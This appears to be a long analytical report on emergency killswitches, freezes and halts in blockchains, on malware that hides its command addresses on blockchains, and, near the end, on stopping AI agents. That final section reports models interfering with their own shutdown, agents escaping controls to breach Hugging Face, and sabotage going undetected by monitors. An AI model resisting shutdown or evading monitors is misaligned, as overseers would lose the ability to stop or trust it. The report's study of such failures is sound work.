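The DAO had raised ether worth about $150 million. An investor who wanted to leave could split off a share of the money into a new fund, called a child DAO. The DAO's program sent the money before it recorded the payment, so a recipient could request and receive another payment before the record changed. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the total, into a child DAO.

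The child DAO had the same rules as its parent, and these prevented the attacker from withdrawing anything for about 27 days. The delay gave Ethereum's developers time to respond, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Nobody could pause The DAO, so a group of volunteers used the attacker's method to move most of the remaining ether into other child DAOs before another thief could take it.

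The developers proposed a soft fork. From a certain block onwards, miners, who did the work that validators do now, would reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would have frozen the stolen ether without reversing any transaction, giving the community time to decide what to do with it. Someone claiming to be the attacker offered to share a million ether and 100 bitcoins among miners who refused to take part. Nobody established whether the offer was genuine, but it would have made sense for the attacker, who stood to lose all 3.6 million ether if the freeze succeeded.

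The freeze, by contrast, failed because it would have let an attacker slow or stop the whole network. Ethereum charges the sender a fee for every step of computation, even if the transaction fails, which makes overloading the network expensive. Under the soft fork, however, a forbidden transaction would have been invalid, so miners could not have put it in a block or collected its fee. They would often have discovered that it was forbidden only after running it. An attacker could therefore have given miners unlimited work without paying for it.

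Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer explained the problem on the Hacking Distributed blog on 28 June, days before the freeze was due to begin. The developers withdrew the freeze the same day. Checking only the sender or recipient of each transaction would have taken little computation, but it would have missed transactions that reached The DAO through another program.

With the soft fork gone, the community could either accept the theft or adopt a hard fork. In an informal poll weighted by ether, about 87% of the vote supported a hard fork, though holders of only a small fraction of all ether took part. The hard fork took effect on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs into a contract that let investors reclaim their money. Ethereum Classic kept the old rules, so the theft was not reversed there.

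The bribe, if it was real, was an attempt to block the freeze, but the freeze failed because of a design fault. The 27-day wait gave critics time to find and expose the fault. If the freeze had been installed within an hour of the theft, they would have had no time to review it, and the first person to notice the fault might have been someone who wanted to exploit it.

### Balancer's expired pause

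Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts. Its users deposit tokens in shared pools, and traders swap tokens against those pools. On 3 November 2025 a thief exploited a flaw in one type of pool. *The Notorious Bug Digest #6* (Merhej, Lei and Gingu, 2026) attributes the flaw to a loss of precision in the pools' arithmetic. The first reports disagreed about the cause, and some blamed faulty permission checks.

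Estimates of the loss also differ. Payment Expert's *Open source proves vital in $128m Balancer hack* (2025) cites the security firm PeckShield's estimate of $128.64 million. In a later analysis cited by Elem and Talmon, Balancer put the theft at $94.8 million and reported that $45.7 million was recovered or protected.

Balancer's vulnerable pools could be paused only for a fixed period after they were created. Elem and Talmon explain that the designers wanted each pool to become unchangeable eventually. By November 2025 the period had ended for the version 5 pools, and nobody could pause them. The version 6 pools were still within their period, and a pause contained the losses there. ForkLog reports that an emergency system run by the monitoring firm Hypernative suspended the version 6 pools automatically. Elem and Talmon, in a fuller account, say that Balancer's team triggered the pause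 after Hypernative detected the attack.

The same thief attacked two versions of a product on the same day. Both versions had the same flaw, but only one could still be paused. This is unusually direct evidence that a pause can limit a theft. It does not show how much the pause helped, because the two versions' pools held different amounts of money and the thief may have preferred the larger pools.

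The people who once held the power to pause Balancer's version 5 pools no longer had it when the pools were emptied. Nobody had blocked a shutdown, and those people could not have prevented the loss even if they had all been honest, available and in agreement.

An expiry date can still help an attacker. The date is public, so a thief who finds a flaw early can wait until the power to pause expires before using it, though someone else may report or exploit the flaw in the meantime. There is no evidence that Balancer's thief waited, but a designer who sets a date has to assume that someone could.

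#### What the expiry was for

The expiry had a good purpose, because an attacker cannot capture a pause power that has lapsed. Depositors in the version 5 pools had that protection every day until the theft, and nobody can know how many captures it prevented. The large loss from one theft therefore doesn't prove that Balancer was wrong to let the power lapse.

The choice of a fixed period is harder to defend, because it rested on the assumption that a pool that had survived for a certain time was safe. Several of the affected pools had been running for years, which was partly why people trusted them, but the flaw had been there all along. Elem and Talmon propose making the expiry depend on security checks instead of a fixed period.

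#### Rescue without a pause

Since nobody could pause the older pools, some defenders took the money before the thief could, as volunteers had done at The DAO. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal to Balancer's token holders, list about $3.9 million that outsiders recovered and $4.1 million that Balancer moved with help from the security firm Certora. The $4.1 million came from older pools that were at risk but not yet attacked.

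Balancer had prepared for such rescues by adopting an agreement that offered outsiders 10% of whatever they saved, up to $1 million per operation, if they gave their legal names and passed sanctions checks. Three rescuers on the Arbitrum network gave up the reward by not identifying themselves. Certora was already working for Balancer and was not eligible.

The Certora operation seems to have rescued pools on Ethereum a little over nine days after the first thefts. To decide who should be repaid, Balancer used records of who owned each pool at a particular block. For the rescued pools on Ethereum, that block came about 67,400 blocks after the one used for the first thefts, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If Balancer took the records at the time of the rescue, which seems likely, several vulnerable pools stayed open to attack for more than a week.

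The rescues recovered a total of about $8 million, less than a tenth of even the lower estimate of the theft. StakeWise, whose tokens the thief had taken from the pools, recovered far more with its own switch. Its emergency multisig destroyed about $20.7 million worth of the stolen tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an account that StakeWise's DAO controlled. ForkLog reports that this recovered 73.5% of the stolen osETH, StakeWise's token for staked ether.

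StakeWise and Balancer drew opposite lessons. Elem and Talmon report that StakeWise's team started a vote on giving up the power it had just used, which would remove a target for corruption but leave nothing to use against the next thief. Balancer gave its new pools longer pause powers and round-the-clock monitoring, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). Both decisions may have been right, because StakeWise's power could be used to take tokens from any holder, which made it much more dangerous in the wrong hands than a pause.

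### The Sonic freeze and the tokens that left anyway

Other exchanges had copied Balancer's code, including the flaw. One was Beets, on the Sonic blockchain. Merhej and colleagues put the theft there at about $3 million, in tokens that represent staked S, Sonic's own currency.

Sonic's security team received an alert at 3:45 a.m. Eastern time on 3 November and activated a mechanism it had planned to introduce in a later upgrade, according to PANews' *Sonic initiates security mechanisms to counter potential attacks on the Beets protocol* (2025). Within two hours the team had frozen the thief's accounts.

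The freeze removed all the S from an account and prevented it from receiving more. Every transaction on Sonic costs a fee in S, so the thief could no longer pay to send one. However, the program that managed the stolen tokens still recorded the thief as their owner, and it let owners authorise transfers in another way, without paying a fee. The freeze did not block this method.

The tokens did not move for about eight days. On 11 November, PANews' *Balancer hackers used the Permit authorization to transfer 195 frozen STS tokens* (2025) reported that the thief had moved them to a new address and exchanged them for other currencies. Elem and Talmon calculate that 78.5% of the funds were lost.

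In a Sonic forum thread, *~27M S Reallocation to Beets V2 LPs Affected by the Balancer Exploit*, Beets counted the remaining 5,829,196.72 S as still frozen and recoverable. This was 21.49% of the roughly 27.1 million S it had originally requested for its users. Coinspeaker quotes a January 2026 announcement that Sonic had distributed the 5.8 million S to the victims.

#### Did the freeze make things worse?

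A contributor to the forum thread argued that the freeze had done harm by creating a "false safety net". Berachain and Gnosis Chain, two other blockchains affected by the flaw, had used forks to recover their users' money. The contributor thought Sonic's apparent success had removed the pressure to do the same. They also suggested that Sonic could have saved more by waiting until the thief had exchanged the tokens for S, which the freeze did cover, but admitted this was clear only in hindsight.

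Waiting would have been risky because the thief might have chosen another currency, and eventually did. The complaint about a fork is more persuasive, but eight days is not long to arrange one. Gnosis Chain carried out its hard fork in December, about a month after the theft, and could wait that long only because earlier freezes had held. Sonic would probably have had to halt its whole chain to keep the money in place.

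Berachain halted its entire chain. Rekt News' *Balancer* places the halt two hours after the exploit started, so Berachain reacted about as quickly as Sonic, which used a much narrower freeze. The halt stopped everyone's transactions but left the thief no other way to move the funds. Sonic's freeze disrupted almost no one, but it depended on its designers having anticipated every way a token could move. The Berachain case is weaker evidence for halts than it first appears, because a friendly hacker held the $12.86 million at stake and returned it, and a determined thief would have tested the halt more severely.

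#### Evasion and bad design

At Sonic the thief deliberately went around the switch, which no one did at Balancer. The thief's cleverness still doesn't explain the loss, because a freeze exists to hold somebody who wants to get out, and the designers should have expected the thief to try every method the token allowed. By contrast, Hutchins's switch for WannaCry worked, and the attackers tried to overwhelm it from outside by flooding its address.

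The remedies also differ. More capacity kept WannaCry's address online, but Sonic needed a freeze that its designers had tested against each token's own rules. Neither more capacity nor more honest keyholders would have helped it. Merhej and colleagues recommend building freezes into the token's program, where they can cover every kind of transfer. That solves the technical problem but moves control of the switch from the people who run the chain to the people who control each token. It also means that a chain with hundreds of tokens would need hundreds of working freezes.

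Sonic Labs, the company behind the chain, said it would explore an emergency mechanism with published rules, which validators would have to approve through a hard fork. The freeze it had used in November had no such approval, so users had to accept a private power over accounts that also did not work properly.

Beets also tried to compensate its users from tokens that Sonic had set aside to attract new users, a step that would have been largely unnecessary if the freeze had held. It first asked for the full 27.1 million S. Supporters said that Sonic depended on Beets and needed to keep its depositors. Opponents objected that every later victim would expect the same treatment, and some alleged that people connected with Sonic Labs owned much of the affected money. Beets later reduced its request by the amount still frozen, then withdrew the proposal before any vote.

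### Malicious software with no address to seize

Most malicious software is easier to stop than WannaCry's successors. Infected computers need to receive instructions and send back stolen data, so they contact a server at an address the software's operator controls. *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026) calls this channel the most fragile part of an operation. Once defenders find the address, the hosting company can disconnect the server, the registrar can suspend the domain name and a court can order its seizure. Researchers who take over the address can also see which computers are infected and warn their owners.

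Every domain name an operator uses has a killswitch that someone else controls, but those who control it do not always use it. Patsakis and Casino (2019) note in *Hydras and IPFS* that registrars often respond slowly to the police and that some have accepted bribes. A bribed registrar is a clear case of deliberate blocking, and investigators usually respond by going to someone else who can order or carry out a shutdown, such as a court or the hosting company.

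Operators have also tried to avoid depending on any single address. Some programs calculate hundreds or thousands of possible domain names a day, and the operator needs to register only a few of them. Defenders respond by working out how the names are calculated and registering or blocking them in advance. Other programs pass instructions directly between infected computers, so there is no central server. These networks are harder to take down, but police forces and security companies disrupted one of them, Gameover Zeus, in 2014.

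#### Instructions on a blockchain

More recently, operators have stored the server's address on a public blockchain. Raghuprasad describes operators who put it in Bitcoin transactions, smart contracts or notes attached to Solana transactions. The infected computer looks up the record and connects to that server. The lookup is free and requires no transaction.

Defenders can still seize the server, but the operator can publish a new address on the blockchain, and every infected computer will find it. No registrar can suspend the record, and copies of the blockchain are spread across thousands of computers. Halting the entire chain would disrupt it for all its users and would not erase the data already recorded. If the chain's validators can freeze accounts, they could in principle stop the operator from publishing a new address, and police could then seize the last server. The operator could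 avoid this by choosing a chain whose validators lack that power or by using several chains at once.

Patsakis and Casino examined content-addressed storage. An ordinary web address identifies where a file is kept, but an address in the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is calculated from the file's contents, so any participating computer with a copy can supply the file. The address therefore keeps working after the file is removed from one computer, as long as another still has a copy.

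Researchers designed a system for controlling infected computers through IPFS and tested it in experiments. Their program could generate so many possible addresses that blocking them all would be impractical, and they concluded that there was "no apparent take-down mechanism". That is a little too strong, because a file disappears from IPFS if nobody keeps a copy, so the operator has to make sure that somebody does. The researchers were warning about something that could be built, and the misuse they had actually seen was simpler, with criminals using IPFS to host fake login forms.

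The operators in these cases chose a system that has no killswitch, so there was none to block or break. They often chose it for the same reason that law-abiding users do, which is that police, censors and bribed registrars cannot remove its records.

#### What defenders can still do

Raghuprasad advises defenders to rely less on lists of bad domains and more on watching their own computers. An infected machine has to query a blockchain to find its instructions. That traffic should stand out in a hospital or a law firm, but a company that works with cryptocurrency will find it much harder to separate from normal business. Defenders can also examine a computer's memory, because the malware eventually has to decode its instructions there.

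The blockchain's permanence also gives investigators some help. Once they identify the operator's records, they can read every address published there, including those the operator has stopped using, which may let them connect attacks that looked unrelated.

All of this takes skill, and each organisation has to do it separately. Hutchins spent about $10 and protected every computer that could reach his server, including those whose owners had never heard of WannaCry. A small business without a security team could benefit from that kind of shutdown, but it is unlikely to notice an odd blockchain query on its own network.

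## Statistics on emergency powers in blockchains

Captures and failed shutdowns become famous because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how many blockchains have a killswitch or how well one works when its lawful holders use it. Killswitches are also hard to count because many are undisclosed.

### How many chains can freeze an account

The widest count comes from Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025). The exchange's security team examined the code of 166 networks and concluded that 16 could already stop chosen accounts from sending transactions. Another 19 could gain this ability with fairly small changes. Together, these 35 networks make up 21% of those examined.

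The 16 chains keep their lists of blocked accounts in three places. On five, including BNB Chain and VeChain, developers write the list into the published software, where anyone can read it. On ten, including Sui and Aptos, each validator keeps the list in a private settings file. HECO, a chain started by the exchange Huobi, keeps it in a smart contract, where an administrator can block an account immediately. A thief who obtained the HECO administrator's powers could do the same, but on Sui would have to get new settings onto many validators' machines.

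Several chains added the power to block addresses after a theft. VeChain blocked 469 addresses in December 2019 after losing about $6.6 million. BNB Chain added it in October 2022, after an attacker forged 2 million BNB, worth about $570 million. Its validators first halted the chain, and the attacker moved only $100–110 million to other networks. Aptos added a blocklist on 4 July 2025, six weeks after Sui used one.

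Bybit has conflicting interests in the findings. It had lost about $1.5 billion to thieves earlier that year, so it stood to gain from chains that can freeze stolen money. But it also competes with the exchanges that started BNB Chain and HECO, and could benefit from making those chains look centralised. The code is public, so others can check the findings.

The method is a bigger reason for caution. Bybit's team wrote instructions for an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, refined them until the model analysed Sui correctly, and then ran them on all 166 networks. Analysts reviewed the results by hand and found that the model had wrongly flagged Symbol, where users can only block payments to themselves. On Plume, the team at first missed a freezing function because it was in a separate code repository. Manual review of flagged chains catches false flags more easily than missed functions.

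The count also misses powers that people have used. Bybit put Sonic, Berachain and Flow in neither group, though all three were among the 166 networks. Sonic had frozen a thief's accounts nine days before Bybit (2025) announced its findings on 12 November. Berachain had already halted its whole chain, and Flow's validators halted theirs in December, though halting a chain is a different power from freezing accounts. If validators will install whatever software the developers send them, a chain can gain the power to freeze accounts within hours.

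Bybit also did not look for powers held by the issuers of individual tokens, except on some secondary networks. Ethereum is in neither group, although Tether and Circle can freeze their own tokens there. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of chains that have, or nearly have, freezing functions in their code, but a poor estimate of the share of users who hold assets that someone else can freeze.

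VeChain objected to its place on Bybit's list. Elem and Talmon report that it did not deny being able to block accounts, but said that validators enforced the blocklist and that the community had authorised it by a vote in 2019. Bybit had grouped chains by what their software could do, while VeChain's objection concerned who could decide to use it. Both matter because an attacker needs a working freeze function and control over the people who operate it.

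### How concentrated the votes are

A vote offers little protection if a few people can decide it. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, in which voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, covers four large protocols in November 2022 and May 2023. Tens or hundreds of thousands of addresses held each protocol's governance token, but the top 100 addresses held more than 80% of it.

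Some researchers measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one holder has nearly everything. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports coefficients above 0.94 for voting power in every DAO it covers, and 0.99 for Compound, Uniswap and ENS, which manages a naming system on Ethereum. The coefficient does not measure how many people an attacker would have to corrupt. If 500 out of 50,000 holders owned all the tokens in equal amounts, it would be 0.99, and the attacker would still need 251 of them for a majority. It would be 0 for three validators with a third of the stake each, even though any one of them could stop the chain.

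The Nakamoto coefficient measures more directly how many validators an attacker would need to control. In *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus*, Motepalli and Jacobsen (2025) define one version as the smallest number of validators who together hold at least a third of the stake, which is enough to stop new blocks or keep particular transactions out. They express this number as a percentage of all validators. They applied this and other measures to ten chains, including Sui, BNB Chain and Aptos, and found stake concentrated among a small group of validators.

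Even this measure treats every validator as independent. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (2026) notes that Ethereum has about a million validators of equal size, so a simple count would make it look extraordinarily dispersed. The paper groups the validators by who controls them and finds that a few holders are far larger than the rest on both Ethereum and Solana.

DAO votes have the same problem. At Uniswap, many token holders delegate their votes to representatives. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that some apparently independent representatives had ties to a16z, a venture capital firm that invested early, and voted the same way. People who delegate to them may unknowingly strengthen the firm's control. Outsiders often cannot check for such ties. Born and colleagues could not identify about a third of the top voters in their sample.

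Exchanges are another uncertain group. In October 2022 their holdings ranged from 3% of the tokens at Uniswap to 22% at Aave, a lending protocol, but the data did not separate the exchanges' own tokens from their customers'. *Slaying the Dragon* reports that exchanges have never used such tokens to vote in DAOs, although the takeover of Steem showed that they could.

Concentrated token ownership helps an attacker who intends to bribe or rob voters, because there are fewer to reach, but it can hinder one who intends to buy votes on the market. If three founders own 60% of the tokens and refuse to sell, an attacker who buys the other 40% still won't have a majority.

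A buyer needs fewer tokens to win a vote when other tokens go unused. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using records from September 2025. In 36 of them, holders had to register their tokens before voting, and in 32 of those, they had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. Compound's holders had registered 1.92 million out of 10 million, so someone who bought and registered another 1.92 million could match every vote then available. The attackers of July 2024 had more than 680,000, about a third of that number, and won because many registered holders did not vote.

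### Sui's freeze after the Cetus theft

On 22 May 2025, a thief exploited an arithmetic bug in Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and took about $223 million. About $61 million reached Ethereum before anyone on Sui could stop it, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The remaining $162 million stayed on Sui in two accounts.

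As Haotian describes in *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, validators froze the thief's accounts by ignoring their transactions. The thief still had the keys, but a signed transfer has no effect if validators leave it out of every block. In the same article, 0x_Todd explains that the freeze was quick because Sui's software already contained a deny list, without which Cetus would have had to contact 113 validators one by one.

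Not all 113 validators had to take part. According to Sui's *Security*, the chain's current documentation, Sui has a two-thirds rule like Ethereum's. Validators with one-third of the voting power can therefore keep a transaction out. If all 113 had held equal stakes, 38 would have been enough, and fewer would have been needed if those with larger stakes had joined in. An attacker who controlled the same validators could have frozen an innocent account just as easily.

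People disagreed about who had made the decision. The Sui Foundation, which supports the chain's development, denied that it could block addresses or control validators, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test*. 0x_Todd agreed that each validator could edit its own list, but said that most automatically adopted the one Sui's developers distributed. If so, an attacker who controlled the distributed list might not need to corrupt any validators.

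#### The vote to return the money

Freezing the money did not return it, because moving it still required the thief's signature. Mysten Labs, the company that develops Sui, proposed code that would let a chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check. It withdrew the proposal within hours, after protests, and Cetus then asked for a vote.

Under the terms in Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), each validator's vote counted according to its stake, and token holders could influence the result by moving their stake to a validator they agreed with. Voting opened on 27 May for up to seven days, but could end after two if the remaining votes could not defeat the proposal. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that voting ended on 29 May. Validators with 90.9% of the stake had voted yes.

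The result far exceeded what the rules required. More than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outnumber the no votes, so slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have approved the recovery on a low turnout. Validators would still have had to install the upgrade, which let a specified address act for the thief's accounts only in two transactions fixed in advance.

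The Foundation left its own stake out of the count to remain neutral. This was sensible, but the Foundation did not withdraw completely. It organised the vote, offered Cetus a loan and held two of the six keys to the wallet that received the money. Cetus and the security firm OtterSec held two keys each. Any payment needed four signatures, so no organisation could release the money alone or block the other two.

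This was a lawful use of a killswitch, and the vote gave the recovery unusually strong support. The original freeze had weaker consent. Bybit found that Sui had had the function since April 2023, but the public learned of it only when validators used it. Token holders could hardly have agreed beforehand to a power they had never heard of, although they had chosen the validators who used it.

### Other lawful halts and freezes

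In December 2025, someone exploited a flaw in the Flow blockchain to create counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. Validators halted the network, then restarted it with restrictions on 1,060 accounts, fewer than 0.01% of the total. A community council authorized by the validators destroyed the counterfeits. Elem and Talmon point out that everyone else kept their legitimate transactions, which reversing the chain to an earlier state would have erased.

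Gnosis Chain's hard fork after the Balancer theft recovered $9.4 million of frozen assets. As on Sui, a small group kept the money frozen while a larger group decided what to do with it.

Token issuers used their powers on a larger scale in 2026. In January, Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze up to then. It used the same power after the Binance theft in October to freeze more than eight times as much.

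### What happened in 705 incidents

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and sorted them by whether an emergency power could have helped.

| Type of incident | Number | Losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Economic collapses, such as Terra and FTX | 10 | $61.80 billion |
| Other losses that no switch could have prevented, such as phishing | 94 | $7.41 billion |
| Technical exploits open to intervention | 601 | $9.60 billion |
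| Exploits where someone did intervene (part of the 601) | 130 | $7.51 billion |

Someone intervened in 22% of the exploits where intervention was possible, but those cases account for 78% of the money involved. Large thefts attract more attention, and protocols that hold a lot of money are more likely to have a killswitch. The $7.51 billion is the size of the incidents, not the amount that interventions saved.

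The figure of 601 is probably too high because it includes flash loan attacks, which can begin and end within one transaction, as the Beanstalk attack did. In those cases, a pause can only prevent a second attack.

Elem and Talmon chose 52 interventions with verified times and outcomes to examine closely. Each case has a success score from 0% to 100%, and the success figures are averages of these scores, not the proportion of cases that succeeded.

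| Holder of the switch | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Key group | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Full vote | 5 | Days or weeks | 87.8% |

The times support the expectation that fewer people act faster, but Elem and Talmon measure them from the first credible alert, so they exclude delays in noticing the theft. The operators of Ronin, a blockchain for games, took six days to detect a $625 million theft in 2022, so a keyholder who acted half an hour after the alarm would have saved very little.

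Individual cases can also differ a lot from the median. When thieves began taking about $50 million from the lending protocol Radiant Capital in October 2024, its council stopped the theft on every affected chain after 114 minutes. Key groups can act in much less than 30 minutes if they have prepared. Liqwid, another lending protocol, gave its core team a switch that needs one signature and should work within 5 to 15 minutes.

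The success scores are less informative. With nine delegated bodies in the sample, changing one score from 100% to zero would lower their average by 11 points, most of their lead over key groups. Delegated bodies may also have faced easier cases or belonged to better-run protocols. The scores also vary widely. For interventions that affected a whole protocol or network, the mean was 40.4% but the median was 10.0%, because a few very successful interventions raised the mean, while in many other cases nearly everything had been lost.

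#### Why votes appear to do so well

The 87.8% for votes is the average of five scores. The Ethereum fork after The DAO theft, the Gnosis hard fork and MakerDAO's response to trouble at USDC each scored 100%. The Sui recovery scored 73%, and VeChain's blocklist 66%.

In at least three of these cases, voters could take their time because the money could not be moved yet. Sui's validators had frozen the thief's accounts, earlier freezes held the funds on Gnosis Chain, and The DAO's own rules made the thief wait about 27 days. MakerDAO's vote adjusted an exchange facility after USDC lost its fixed value, so voters did not have to act before a thief could move the money.

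The sample also leaves out attacks that were over before a vote could be held. Euler Finance, a lending protocol without an immediate emergency override, lost $197 million in March 2023 and got the money back by negotiating. Elem and Talmon reasonably don't count that as containment by vote. But if protocols without a faster switch lose everything before anyone can vote, the average for votes doesn't include those losses.

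The figure is therefore evidence that a vote can authorise the return of frozen money, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a vote can stop a theft in progress. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the cases are mostly recovery-stage or hybrid. They also moved two incidents out of the group after a reviewer questioned the coding, which can change the result considerably in a group of five.

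#### How concentrated the losses are

Elem and Talmon report that fewer than 50 of the 601 exploits account for about 80% of the losses. A switch's value therefore depends mostly on how well it performs in a very large theft that may never happen.

They go further and claim that the losses follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of a loss falls as a fixed power of its size. They test this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. The gap is 0.150, or 15 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.001.

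They treat this as confirmation, but a p-value that low ordinarily counts against the fit. If the losses followed the fitted power law, random variation would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand samples. The result would support them only if it came from a test that rejected some other distribution, and they describe no such test. The losses are concentrated whether or not they follow a power law, because other distributions can also put most of the total in a few large events.

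### Putting a price on a switch

Elem and Talmon also offer a formula for choosing between emergency mechanisms. For a mechanism *m* and possible incidents *h*, it is

expected cost(*m*) = *C*(*m*) + Σ Pr(*h*) × [*T*(*m*) × *D*(*h*) + *B*(*m*)].

*C* is the standing cost of centralisation, which users bear even if nobody uses the switch. Pr(*h*) is the probability of incident *h*, *T* is the time to contain it, *D* is the damage per unit of time, and *B* is the disruption from using the switch. The sum runs over all possible incidents, and the designer picks the mechanism with the lowest total.

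They estimate *C* from a protocol's market value, a discount for the mechanism and the community's sentiment. A program scored 271 forum and social media posts on a scale from −1 (hostile) to +1 (supportive), and the reported average was +0.028. In their formula, that average would reduce the standing cost by less than 3%, and it is too close to neutral to support their suggestion that communities tend to accept interventions.

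The formula's main gap is the lack of a separate term for hostile triggering. *C* might include some of that risk, if investors pay less for a token because they fear that someone will capture the switch. Adding "hostile shutdown" to the list of incidents does not solve the problem, because Pr(*h*) is the same for every mechanism, whereas the chance of capture depends on who holds the switch. Elem and Talmon cite the risk of malicious triggering as one reason why a switch like MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since withdrawn, is difficult to maintain.

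An invented example shows how much the missing term can matter. Suppose a protocol has a 5% chance each year of an exploit that costs $1 million an hour, and a hostile shutdown would cost $50 million. A key group would take 30 minutes to stop the exploit and has a 1% yearly risk of capture. A council would take 75 minutes but has a capture risk of 0.27%, the figure calculated earlier for a 4-of-7 group of independent holders.

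| Expected yearly cost | Key group | Council |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploit | 5% × 0.5 × $1m = $0.025m | 5% × 1.25 × $1m = $0.0625m |
| Hostile shutdown | 1% × $50m = $0.5m | 0.27% × $50m = $0.135m |
| Total | $0.525m | About $0.20m |

Without the capture term, the key group costs less than half as much as the council. With it, the council is much cheaper.

The ranking would reverse again if the council's capture risk rose above about 0.93%. If its members all signed through one vulnerable program and the risk rose to 1.27%, the key group would be cheaper, provided it did not share the weakness. The key group would also be the better choice in a theft of more than about $9.7 million an hour, because acting 45 minutes sooner would be worth more than the council's greater resistance to capture.

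That last result holds only while there is money left to save. The formula multiplies time by damage with no upper limit, but a contract holds a finite amount. If a thief can empty it in 20 minutes, a switch that takes 30 minutes is no better than one that takes 75.

The example leaves out the ongoing drawbacks of centralisation, disruption from lawful use, false alarms, and the chance that a stop fails because holders are absent or an attacker blocks them. The low success scores suggest that such failures are too common to ignore. Including them could favour either side, depending on how many of the seven council members answer at night.

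Another weakness is that Elem and Talmon treat disruption as a one-time shock, however long a stop lasts. They argue that a three-hour pause is not three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. In one version, they estimate the cost of disruption from the share of the system affected, an adjustment for the community's culture and the average trading volume in a single minute. With no cultural adjustment, the estimated cost of stopping a whole chain that trades $1.44 billion a day is $1 million, whether the stop lasts an hour or a month. Ignoring duration may be tolerable when a lawful holder restarts the chain promptly, but someone who has captured the switch may not intend to restart it.

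## Evidence and proposals on AI agents and AI chips

Unlike a blockchain, an AI agent might react to being halted. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by browsing websites, writing code or making payments. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. Designers therefore cannot assume that an agent will obey a stop order or pass it on.

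Delegating the halt decision to AI agents matters most in a network with many operators. Suppose ten ferry companies run a blockchain together and let agents operate their validators overnight and decide whether a halt message is genuine. If seven of the companies use agents built on the same model, those seven can keep the chain running. A halt then works only if that model's agents comply, so the seven companies effectively act as a single holder of the switch. If the message orders the shutdown of the model itself, the switch works only if the system it is meant to stop complies.

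The bridge owner benefits too. A false message that deceives the model at one company will probably deceive it at the others, and four companies are enough to halt the network. Having one copy of a model check another's decision adds little protection, because the copies share their judgement.

### How AI companies stop their own agents

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful AI system can't be shut off at a single point, because it runs across many computers. AI companies are therefore combining several ways of detecting and stopping dangerous behaviour. OpenAI overhauled its procedure after its agents escaped their controls and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another AI now monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must pause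 the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

The rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, so an attacker could cause pauses by making harmless agents set off more alarms than staff can check in half an hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but the company redesigned its response after studying that breach, so the next incident will be a better test.

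Anthropic tested how often its own monitoring detects sabotage by running 40 simulated attacks and giving it ten attempts to detect each one. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Axios reports a detection rate of 50%, which fits these results only if detecting an attack once in ten attempts is enough. If the monitoring caught each of the other 12 attacks between one and nine times, its average detection rate on a single attempt was between 23% and 47%. This lower rate is the relevant one for a saboteur who needs to succeed only once. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot.

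Both companies hold the switch for their own models. A network of agents from many companies has no single organisation in that role unless its members create one.

### Bittensor's firewall

Bittensor is a blockchain that pays participants in its own token, TAO, for AI work they do on their own computers. At 7:06 p.m. UTC on 2 July 2024, a thief began emptying its users' wallets. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes later. At 7:41 it put the validators behind a firewall in "safe mode", so no other computers could connect to the chain and all transactions stopped. The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* reported at the time that the thief had taken about 32,000 TAO.

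The wallets were vulnerable because their owners had installed a fake version of Bittensor's software. Manifold, a company that helped with the response, explains in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) that someone had used leaked credentials to upload the fake version to PyPI, a public library of software packages, on 22 May. The thief then waited almost six weeks before stealing the money. Manifold and another team trapped some of it and stopped the thief from using a bridge to another blockchain.

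An administrator of Bittensor's Discord chat told users about the halt, but the foundation carried it out. Only 15 minutes passed between detection and the halt, too little for a vote of token holders. It is more revealing that one organisation could cut off the validators by itself. However independent they were otherwise, the validators shared a point of control, and an intruder with the foundation's firewall access could have halted the chain just as quickly. The foundation cut the links between computers, as a hostile outsider would do to jam the ferry network.

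This was a fast and reasonable response to a theft, but it would work poorly against a dangerous AI model on Bittensor. The model would keep running on a participant's own computer and would lose only its payments.

### Stopping a stranger's agent from outside

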